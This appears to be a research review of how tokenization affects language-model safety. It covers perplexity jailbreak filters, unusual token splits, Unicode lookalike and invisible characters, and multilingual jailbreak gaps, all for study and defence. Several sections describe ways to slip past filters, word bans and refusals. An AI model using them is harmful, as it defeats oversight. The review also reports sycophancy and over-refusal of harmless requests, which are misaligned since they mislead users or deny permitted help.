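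The filters let through at most 1% of the attack prompts, but they also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts when checking whole prompts and 8.9% when checking windows. The whole-prompt rate ranged from 2.7% with one model to 11.1% with another, although each model had its own threshold. Jain and colleagues considered these false-alarm rates too high for automatic blocking and suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks. Attacks designed to have low perplexity sometimes passed, but they were also less effective.

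Averaging over tokens makes perplexity depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a sentence has a total negative log-probability of 120 nats. If the tokenizer splits it into 30 tokens, the average is 4 nats per token and the perplexity is e⁴, or about 55. If it splits it into 90 tokens, the average is 1.33 and the perplexity is about 3.8. A monitor with a perplexity threshold of 20 would flag the first version and pass the second, even though the model assigns both the same total probability.

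A threshold set on English can therefore miss gibberish in a fragmented script. If scrambling the 90-token sentence doubled its total to 240 nats, its perplexity would rise only to 14 and the sentence would still pass. The filter can also flag ordinary text in a language the model predicts poorly. If a translation into Mizo had a total of 300 nats over 60 tokens, its perplexity would be about 148, and the filter would flag it.

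Filters that read text in fixed-size windows of tokens add another distortion. A ten-token window may cover a clause in English but only a single word in Nepali. Text split into more tokens also has more windows, and any one of them can trigger the filter.

Dividing the total by bytes or characters removes the dependence on token count. The table shows this for three invented translations of one sentence, each with a total of 120 nats. The byte counts are based on the averages that Land and Arnett measured for each language.

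| Language | Tokens | Characters | Bytes | Perplexity | Nats per character | Nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 120 | 121 | 55 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 90 | 120 | 301 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Korean | 45 | 60 | 140 | 14 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

If another tokenizer split the Hindi sentence into 45 tokens and the total stayed the same, the sentence's perplexity would rise from 3.8 to 14, but the last two columns would not change. Within one language, normalisation therefore makes a threshold more stable when a developer changes tokenizers.

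Neither bytes nor characters are a fair unit across all scripts. Per byte, the Hindi sentence seems far more predictable than the English one, because each Devanagari letter takes three bytes. Counting characters corrects this for Hindi but makes Korean seem twice as surprising as English, because each Korean character holds several letters. Normalisation also doesn't correct for a model's weaker knowledge of some languages, which raises the total whatever the unit.

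A separate threshold for each language, based on ordinary text in that language, would address both problems. The program would have to identify the language of each prompt, which is difficult for short or mixed text. If it identified the language by script, it would apply the English threshold to Hindi typed in Latin letters. Jain and colleagues used only English prompts, so their false-alarm rates don't measure how well a filter would work in any other language.

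## How models respond when words are split differently

Token-level methods mostly act on what a model writes, but a model also reads tokens, including its own earlier output. Developers train models almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, the sequences a tokenizer normally produces, but other sequences can still reach a model. A word ban can make a model spell a word in unusual pieces, which it then reads back as context. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) adds that developers sometimes prune or replace a vocabulary after training, which changes how the tokenizer splits the same text.

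The number of ways to tokenize a text grows quickly with its length. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example vocabulary containing the single letters plus *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. The canonical tokenization of "revolution" is one token. In any other sequence, *re*, *ol* and *ution* can each be kept whole or split into letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 alternatives and nine sequences in all. A text of ten such words has 9¹⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

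### English as the favourable case

Many models still perform well when English text is split in ways they were not trained on. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the questions split at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% respectively. A different split can even improve performance, as when grouping the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy on arithmetic from 36.5% to 70.2%.

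Base models did much worse. When they received a question one character at a time, they wrote garbled English with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". They could still recognise oddly split words. Llama's base version correctly repeated 90.8% of them, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. But neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models treat an unusual split as a misspelling. A base model imitates the misspelling, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the user writes. If this explanation is right, models should be less robust to unusual splits in languages with less instruction training.

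### The test in 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages and eight scripts. To sample splits, they treated each token as a step from one position in the string to a later one, so every route from start to end is a valid token sequence. They chose each step in proportion to the number of routes that continue from it, which makes all routes equally likely. In the toy vocabulary, one route starts with *revolution*, four with *re* and four with *r*, so these first steps have probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

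Sampling this way tends to split words into many small pieces. The nine sequences for "revolution" average 6.3 tokens, while the canonical sequence has one. Ghosh and Jyothi re-split the user's whole prompt, including the instructions and answer options, and averaged the results over five random samples.

The table shows how far scores fell relative to canonical tokenization, averaged across languages. A 25% drop would take a score from 80 to 60.

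| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 27.5% | 19.9% | 7.9% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 24.4% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Exam questions | 20.4% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Science questions | 24.3% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 25.8% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 20.2% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Average, random splits | 23.8% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
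| Average, one token per character | 41.0% | 16.1% | 20.9% |

Llama's average drop is nearly twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, although the two studies used different tasks. The drop was somewhat smaller in larger versions of Qwen3, falling on mathematics problems from 21.1% with 4 billion parameters to 16.2% with 14 billion. Ghosh and Jyothi tested no models larger than that, so current frontier models could be much less sensitive.

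Longer input explains part of the loss. In another test on the science questions, Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. Qwen3 8B's accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but fell from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the gap largely persists. However, the average drop over the 24 languages they list is about 3.6%, less than half of the 8.5% for unrestricted splits. Moving token boundaries therefore lowers accuracy even when the input is barely longer, but splits of nearly canonical length probably also move fewer boundaries, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of moved boundaries.

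Different splits also change a model's internal representations. Ghosh and Jyothi took the hidden state at the end of each sentence and searched for the translation whose hidden state was most similar. All three models found the right translation less often when the sentences had unusual splits. Thai was the most sensitive, while results for Chinese, Japanese and Korean changed relatively little. Monitors that use hidden states, such as PGuard, could therefore be affected, though no one has tested this.

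### How strong the link with fragmentation is

Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to unusual splits. Their published statistical test is narrower than that claim because it doesn't compare languages with one another. It covers four languages, three of which use Latin script, and measures whether, within each one, a model is more likely to fail on questions whose canonical tokenization is more fragmented. Their coefficients imply that one extra token per word lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, but only by about 13% in Basque and 14% in Italian.

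A more controlled experiment, however, found that fertility did not predict how well models handled altered text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers. It tested them in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish on questions with typing errors, unusual characters and other changes that also alter how words split. The two models whose tokenizers produced the most tokens per word lost 17% and 22% of their accuracy on average, compared with an average of 24% across all 14.

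Altıntaş and colleagues changed the text, while Ghosh and Jyothi changed only how it was split into tokens. Together, their experiments suggest that token count alone is a poor guide to how a model will respond. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more. Their most robust tokenizer limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized, for example by using the same token with and without a leading space.

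### The nine languages left out

Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu from their main analysis. Qwen's canonical tokenization of these languages is already close to one token per character, so there is little left to split. Llama also doesn't officially support them.

The next table shows the average number of valid token sequences for a text in four of these languages, and accuracy on the science questions with canonical and random splits.

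| Language | Sequences, Qwen | Sequences, Gemma | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | about 3,400 | about 10⁶⁴ | 57.7% → 52.6% | 65.6% → 53.8% |
| Gujarati | about 13 | about 10⁶⁰ | 54.3% → 52.6% | 60.8% → 56.6% |
| Tamil | about 10¹⁰ | about 10⁷² | 36.1% → 31.4% | 40.8% → 33.7% |
| Telugu | about 10¹⁷ | about 10⁵⁶ | 42.7% → 41.0% | 44.8% → 40.3% |

Qwen appears more robust than Gemma here largely because its tokenizer allows fewer alternative splits, so Gemma's results are more informative. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 14% across the seven excluded languages with published scores, compared with 9.9% in the main analysis. This fits the claim that these languages are more sensitive to how words are split.

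The counts for Qwen also suggest that the sampling never split a character into bytes. If it had, every three-byte character would have added alternatives, and a Gujarati sentence would have far more than 13 of them. The study therefore tests splits between characters, not the byte fragments that cause most of the problems for token bans.

### From wrong answers to weaker refusals

These results all measure task accuracy, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers have shown that altered segmentation can weaken refusals in English, but according to Ghosh and Jyothi, no one has shown this in other languages.

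Lower accuracy could make a model either more or less safe. A model that understands a request less well may not recognise it as harmful, but it may also be unable to give a useful answer. To extend the English finding to Hindi or Thai, researchers would have to measure the unsafe response rate on the same requests in each language, with canonical and altered splits, and compare how much the rate changes. Comparing only the rates with altered splits would include any difference between languages that already existed with canonical splits.

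They would also need to distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones equally well in every language, and to include harmless requests, since a model that misreads its input might refuse more or less of everything. They would have to alter the text to a comparable degree in each language, which is difficult when one language has 13 possible sequences and another has 10⁶⁰. Even a larger change in Hindi would not prove that the tokenizer caused it, because Hindi may also have had less safety training. Models that differ only in their tokenizers, like those of Altıntaş and colleagues, could separate the two explanations, but those models have had no safety training.

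### Training on varied splits

One remedy is to fine-tune a model on the same text split in many ways. Steger and colleagues tried this with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters on English word puzzles, such as counting letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 94.0% with canonical splits and fell by 29.8 percentage points with random ones. After fine-tuning on ten varied splits of each example, this drop almost disappeared, and accuracy on canonical splits stayed about the same. The extra splits used in training do not make the model run slower.

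Models handle random splits better than splits chosen to cause errors, which reduced accuracy to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% after the best training on varied splits. Training on splits sampled evenly from all valid sequences gave better protection than an earlier method that repeatedly divides one token into two. The earlier method can't produce *re* + *vol* + *ution* unless the vocabulary also contains *revol* or *volution*.

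Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether such training carries over from English to other languages. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated 30 times, and tested it on the multilingual set. In the varied version, every group of ten copies had one canonical split, one character-level split and eight other splits of increasing length.

| Training | Canonical splits | Random splits | One token per character | Relative drop, random splits |
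|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

English-only training raised average accuracy across languages by about three points under every kind of split, but most of this gain also appeared when all 30 copies were canonical. The relative drop hardly changed, so the model was better at the task but about as sensitive to splits as before, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation. Varied training mainly prevented the slight increase in sensitivity that came with canonical training.

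The contrast with the near-complete repair in the word puzzles could have several causes. Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training examples and tested the same task in the same language as in training. English text also contains few of the tokens that spell Hindi or Thai, so a model trained on it gets little practice combining them. The obvious next test is to train on varied splits in those languages. Neither study measured refusals.

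### Unicode normalisation

A simpler defence against unusual splits is to decode a prompt to text and tokenize it again, which restores the canonical sequence. This doesn't help when two strings look the same but use different code points. Korean 가 (ga) is normally stored as one code point, which takes three bytes, but a program can also store its two letters, ᄀ and ᅡ, separately, which takes six bytes. The two versions have different tokens, so a word ban based on one can miss the other.

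Unicode normalisation converts such variants to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines several ways to do this, including NFC and NFKC. NFC merges only different encodings of the same character, such as the two versions of 가. NFKC also removes differences of style, such as superscripts, circled digits and the shapes of Arabic letters in different positions. Among the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, Qwen 3's applies NFC, that of Meta's older XGLM applies NFKC, and those of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o apply neither.

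On English text in decorative Unicode characters, the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 11% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 53% across all 14 tokenizers. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which converts decorative characters to plain ones. It also converts m² to m2, so the model can't distinguish the two in its input or output. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

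NFC is much safer, but a streaming monitor must normalise again where chunks join. If one chunk ends in ᄀ and the next begins with ᅡ, each is already normalised, but the joined text is not. Word lists must be normalised in the same way as the text. NFC can also make text longer. For example, it splits the Devanagari letter क़ (qa) into क and a dot, which together take six bytes instead of three.

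Neither form removes the invisible characters that control whether neighbouring letters join. In Farsi, the standard spelling of می‌خواهم (mī-khāham, "I want") contains one, and several Indian scripts use them to select letter shapes. When Altıntaş and colleagues inserted stray invisible characters, accuracy fell on average by 24% in Farsi and not at all in Chinese. They attribute the difference to these characters' legitimate role in Farsi.

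Deleting all invisible characters would remove the stray ones but also damage correct spelling. The evidence that deletion helps is mixed. Two tokenizers that remove or replace invisible characters lost 9% and 19% in Farsi, while two that keep them lost 17% and 18%. For identifiers such as usernames, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) allows joining characters only in limited contexts.

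Normalisation also leaves most lookalikes from different alphabets unchanged. The Consortium publishes a list of about 6,565 characters with their lookalikes, but paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the list is for detecting suspicious text, not for rewriting it. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one would corrupt ordinary Russian and change its tokens.

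The same problem occurs within the Arabic script. Farsi typed on an Arabic keyboard contains Arabic versions of some letters, and this lowered accuracy by 43% on average. NFKC normalization hardly helped, since XGLM's accuracy still fell by 41%. A developer could convert these letters to their Farsi versions, but only after identifying the language. Merging all similar forms of the letter *ye* would also merge the Arabic words على (ʿalā, "on") and علي (ʿAlī, a name).

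## How much of the multilingual safety gap tokenization explains

Language models often answer harmful requests in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili that they would refuse in English. Tokenization is one possible cause, because a model may be less likely to recognise a harmful request that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces. The main rival explanation is that developers have less text to train on in these languages, and far fewer examples of refusals.

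The two explanations are hard to separate because tokenizers are also trained on text, so a language with little text gets few merges and its words split into many tokens. Unsafe answers would therefore be most common in those languages even if tokenization had no effect on safety.

### The gap on translated requests

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) gave six models 200 harmful requests in ten languages. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard English test set. They also tested jailbreaks, but the table shows only the unsafe response rate for plain requests, for five of the models and nine of the languages.

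| Language (script) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Spanish (Latin) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Turkish (Latin) | 6.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| Swahili (Latin) | 5.5% | 6.0% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 33.0% |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 5.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
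| Arabic (Arabic) | 5.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Korean (Hangul) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 8.0% | 1.5% | 15.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The multilingual safety gap is very large for Llama 3.1 8B and small for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 has no such gap, and English is one of its two worst languages. Script predicts these results poorly. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers in Turkish, which uses Latin letters, more than twice as often as in Arabic.

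Atil and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama and two sizes of Qwen, and both sizes in each family use the same tokenizer. The unsafe response rate in Bengali was 54% for the smaller Llama model and 38% for the larger one. For Qwen, it fell from 44.5% to 15.5%. A large part of the Bengali gap therefore depends on something other than how the tokenizer splits Bengali. Telugu hardly improved with size in Llama, possibly because the tokenizer limits improvement or because Telugu text is scarce.

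GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning garbled or irrelevant. The published rates count only unsafe responses. They are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the total of 200 still includes the invalid ones. If so, a model that writes gibberish would appear safer than it is. This may be why the smaller Qwen model had an unsafe rate of only 17% in Swahili, against 39.5% for the larger one. Native speakers checked samples of the labels in the other nine languages, but Atil and colleagues had not yet found a Swahili speaker.

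Unsafe responses were also more common in languages where the models were less accurate on general tests (rank correlation −0.70). This fits both explanations, because either scarce training text or splitting text into more tokens could make a model less accurate.

### Newer open models

More recent open models show that a gap is not inevitable. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested several of them on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. To translate the requests, they replaced the harmful words with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots with harmful terms in the target language. They also filled the same slots with harmless terms to create a matching set of requests that a model should answer.

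| Model | Unsafe, English originals | Unsafe, translated requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, refused every harmful request in English but answered about one in seven of the translated ones. Llama was the least safe model in English. GPT-OSS answered few harmful requests partly because it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones, but Qwen3.5 was almost as safe in translation without refusing so many harmless requests.

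An average over so many languages could hide a serious failure in one of them, but it also limits how large that failure can be. If every language counts equally and all of Qwen3.5's unsafe answers came from a single language, the unsafe rate in that language would be about a quarter, less than half of Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Bengali. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judge models and Neuwinger and colleagues changed the wording of the requests.

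The size and direction of the gap can also depend on the test. Gemma's unsafe rate fell in translation on HarmBench, but on a second set of requests it rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation.

### Swahili and the Latin alphabet

Swahili uses plain Latin letters, so its characters never split into byte fragments. If fragmented characters were the main cause of unsafe answers, models should be safer in Swahili than in Bengali or Thai. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in these languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests with translations checked by native speakers. The paper's failure rate counts both unsafe and garbled responses.

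| Language (script) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 13.7% |
| Italian (Latin) | 5.4% | 22.5% | 14.0% |
| Javanese (Latin) | 9.5% | 39.4% | 19.7% |
| Swahili (Latin) | 32.1% | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 36.8% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Korean (Hangul) | 15.9% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Thai (Thai) | 51.4% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 49.5% | 14.0% | 22.2% |

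Qwen3-8B failed on 94.9% of requests in Swahili, 22.2% in Bengali and 9.5% in Thai. Ghosh and Jyothi found that its tokenizer uses nearly one token per character for Bengali. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, and a token holds at least one Latin letter, so Swahili is almost certainly less fragmented than Bengali.

However, the 94.9% is not a rate of harmful answers, because Qwen3-8B writes poor Swahili. It misread one question about sexual exploitation as one about wedding contributions, and its reply repeated the same few words. Even after the safety training described below, 57.1% of its Swahili responses were garbled and 6.7% were unsafe.

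Llama 3 8B is a clearer case because Qin and colleagues report that garbled responses were negligible outside the Qwen models. The model failed five times as often in Swahili as in Bengali. It also did worse in Italian, a European language with plenty of text online, than in Thai.

Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, with its highest failure rates in Thai and Bengali. Its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and splits several Indian scripts almost entirely into bytes, so a tokenization account would predict this result. With Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the failure rate in Thai fell from 51.4% to 10.8%. But Llama 3 was also trained on far more text, and the failure rate in Swahili rose from 32.1% to 69.5%.

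Comparing the two studies suggests that safety in a language can vary widely under the same tokenizer. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 split text the same way, and both 8-billion-parameter versions were safe in English. In Bengali, the unsafe rate was 54% for Llama 3.1 on HarmBench, while the failure rate for Llama 3 on MultiJail was 14%. The requests differed, but so did the language with the worse result, since Llama 3.1 did worse in Bengali than in Swahili and Llama 3 did much worse in Swahili.

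Qwen3-8B's general knowledge is also weak in Swahili. On four-option multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 63.3% in Bengali, 42.7% in Swahili and 31.2% in Yoruba. Yoruba has tone marks and dotted letters that can raise its token count, but Swahili does not. Accuracy could still fall as fertility (tokens per word) rises across African languages as a group, because the languages with the least text tend to have both the highest fertility and the least training.

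### A correlation with sycophancy

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, argue most directly that tokenization causes the gap. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. The researchers tested six models in 38 languages on topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model found more probable. The score of a reply with N tokens is its average log-probability per token:

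S = (1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher score. The table groups the languages by how much training text they have. The five languages in the last group, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
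|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sycophancy clearly rises as training data becomes scarcer. Shah and colleagues found that it also rises with fertility in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, and they propose that fragmented text fails to trigger a model's learned refusals. They point out that Gemma and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers they describe as designed for Indian scripts, do well in low-resource Indian languages but badly in Khmer and Lao, and they call this causal evidence.

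This result is not causal evidence, because the developers of these models also trained them on more text in Indian languages. Shah and colleagues themselves cite training data as an explanation for it. Their regressions include the amount of training data, language family and script, but not fertility. Adding family and script increased the share of variation explained by 17 to 31 percentage points, but adding that many categories will raise the figure somewhat in any sample of 38 languages. Khmer, Lao and Burmese each have their own script and almost no training data, so we can't use their results to separate the two causes.

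Fertility is also unreliable for these three languages because they do not put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one word.

Tokenization could change the sycophancy score even if the total probability of each reply stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a total log-probability of −40 to an agreeing reply and −45 to a disagreeing one. If both have 20 tokens, their per-token averages are −2.0 and −2.25, and the model counts as sycophantic because the agreeing reply has the higher average. If another tokenizer splits the disagreeing reply into 30 tokens with the same total, its average rises to −1.5 and the result reverses. The direction of this effect across real languages is unknown.

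A model that understands neither reply should choose the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the last group's rates are fairly close to 50%, so they may reflect confusion more than a preference for agreement. Confusion alone can't explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Still, the gap between high-resource languages and the last group was about as large on harmless topics as on dangerous ones, which suggests a general weakness in these languages.

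### The assistant persona in 31 languages

A stronger statistical test compares fertility and the amount of training text in the same regression. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did this for a model's assistant persona, the character in which it answers by default. They asked Qwen3-32B 50 questions in each of 31 languages, first with no role and then while it played 30 roles, such as a soldier or a shaman. They averaged the model's activations in each condition and subtracted:

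assistant axis = average default activations − average role-playing activations

The length of this vector measures how far the default persona is from the roles. The vector's cosine similarity to the English axis measures how similarly the two languages separate the persona from the roles. Similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate measurements of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random error does not explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

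Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as a proxy for training text. They measured fertility in tokens per character. The first two columns of results in the table are rank correlations. The last two are coefficients from a regression that includes both web share and fertility, so each estimates one factor's association while holding the other constant.

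| Measure | Web share alone | Fertility alone | Web share, controlled | Fertility, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the axis | 0.90 | −0.76 | 0.76 | Not significant (p = 0.54) |
| Similarity to English | 0.77 | −0.88 | 0.49 | −0.43 (p = 0.005) |

Fertility is strongly correlated with both length and similarity to English. After controlling for web share, fertility's link with length disappears, but its link with similarity to English remains and is nearly as strong as that of web share. The length result shows that a high correlation with fertility can come entirely from scarce data, while the similarity result is some of the best correlational evidence that tokenization has an effect of its own.

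But web share is an imperfect measure of Qwen's training data. Yoo and colleagues note that Chinese probably makes up more of that data than of the web. Fertility can also reflect the training data, because a tokenizer's merges depend on the text it learned from. Fertility could therefore remain significant in the regression because it corrects for errors in web share, even if splitting words had no effect on the persona.

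Tokens per character is a poor unit for comparing Chinese with alphabetic languages, and the Chinese axis is unusually different from the others. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with tokens per word in the 26 languages that separate words with spaces and reported the same result. With about 30 languages and two closely related predictors, a non-significant coefficient does not prove that fertility has no effect on length.

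The link between the persona and safety is indirect. In languages with less web text, the default persona lies nearer the role-playing end of the English axis, so a jailbreak that asks the model to play a harmful character may not need to shift the persona as far. In a test of such a jailbreak in nine languages, pushing activations away from the assistant persona produced harmful answers 2.1 percentage points more often along a language's own axis than along the English axis. The effect is small, and the fertility regressions did not include harmful answers.

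### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

An experiment can avoid the confounding by changing the tokenizer and keeping the rest of the training the same. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. The "starved" tokenizer covered 419 languages, which left few tokens for any of these five. The "fair" one covered only the five. Other tokenizers covered either two or 20 languages.

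Fairer tokenizers made the model's activations for English and the other language more similar. Von Rad and colleagues measured this by counting how often a sentence's true translation had the most similar activations of any sentence in the other language. With fairer tokenizers, this rate rose substantially in the first half of the model's layers. In the model trained on English and German, it first reached 90% at layer 13 with the starved tokenizer and layer 11 with the fair one.

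The languages also shared more factual knowledge when the tokenizer covered only two languages. The researchers switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured the damage to the same fact in the other. They divided this by the damage from switching off the other language's own neurons for that fact, after subtracting the damage expected from neurons for unrelated facts. For French, the ratio rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one, and for Arabic it rose from 0.10 to 0.33. Chinese showed little systematic improvement.

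However, training on English did not help the other language any more than before. Von Rad and colleagues measured this benefit, called transfer, as

transfer = (L₁ − L₂) ÷ L₁

where L₁ is the prediction error of a model trained on one language and L₂ that of a bilingual model that has seen equally many tokens of that language. Measuring error per byte makes it comparable between tokenizers. If L₁ is 1.000 and L₂ is 1.005, transfer is −0.5%, so adding English slightly hurt. Average transfer from English was −0.19% with the starved tokenizer and −0.68% with the fair one, and the differences among the four tokenizers were not statistically significant. German and French benefited more from English than Arabic and Chinese did under all four.

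These results are mixed for safety. A fairer tokenizer makes the model represent English and Arabic more similarly, which might make a refusal learned in English work more often in Arabic. But if safety behaviour carries over between languages in the same way as the ability to predict text, a fairer tokenizer would not help. The models had no safety training, so we can't tell from this experiment which is true.

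Tokenization did affect general ability in the experiment, since fairer tokenizers lowered prediction error in every language pair. This is partly because each model had a fixed number of tokens, and a fairer tokenizer fits more text into them. The languages were all high-resource, and von Rad and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the results may not extend to larger models or to languages such as Telugu.

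### Safety training with the tokenizer unchanged

The opposite experiment keeps the tokenizer and changes the safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues used their slot method to turn 2,000 English requests into a large training set in 44 languages, with refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. They fine-tuned several models on this set together with ordinary instructions, then trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table compares the models before and after both steps. The first two pairs of columns show averages over many languages on the HarmBench requests, and the last pair shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

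| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |

Unsafe answers fell by more than 80% in all three models, and by nearly as much in languages not in the training set. Olmo improved partly by refusing more requests of every kind. Llama treated the matched harmless requests almost as before, but its refusal rate on a separate test of over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the requests in that test to be harmful. All three models also became worse at mathematics.

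Qin and colleagues had less of this problem with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under better conditions. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The other copy, the student, receives only the Bengali request. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, so nobody has to write example answers.

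The method gives more weight to tokens on which the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's top token)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's top token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. This weighting should suit fragmented scripts, because both copies can often predict the later bytes of a character with near certainty, so those bytes get almost no weight. Without the weights, Llama 3 8B's average failure rate after training was 3.3% instead of 2.0%.

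The training set contained requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The next table shows failure rates on MultiJail before and after training, for the version where the student learns from its own responses.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% → 0.3% | 2.5% → 0.6% |
| Bengali | 49.5% → 5.7% | 14.0% → 2.2% |
| Thai (not in training) | 51.4% → 7.6% | 10.8% → 1.9% |
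| Swahili (not in training) | 32.1% → 3.2% | 69.5% → 4.1% |

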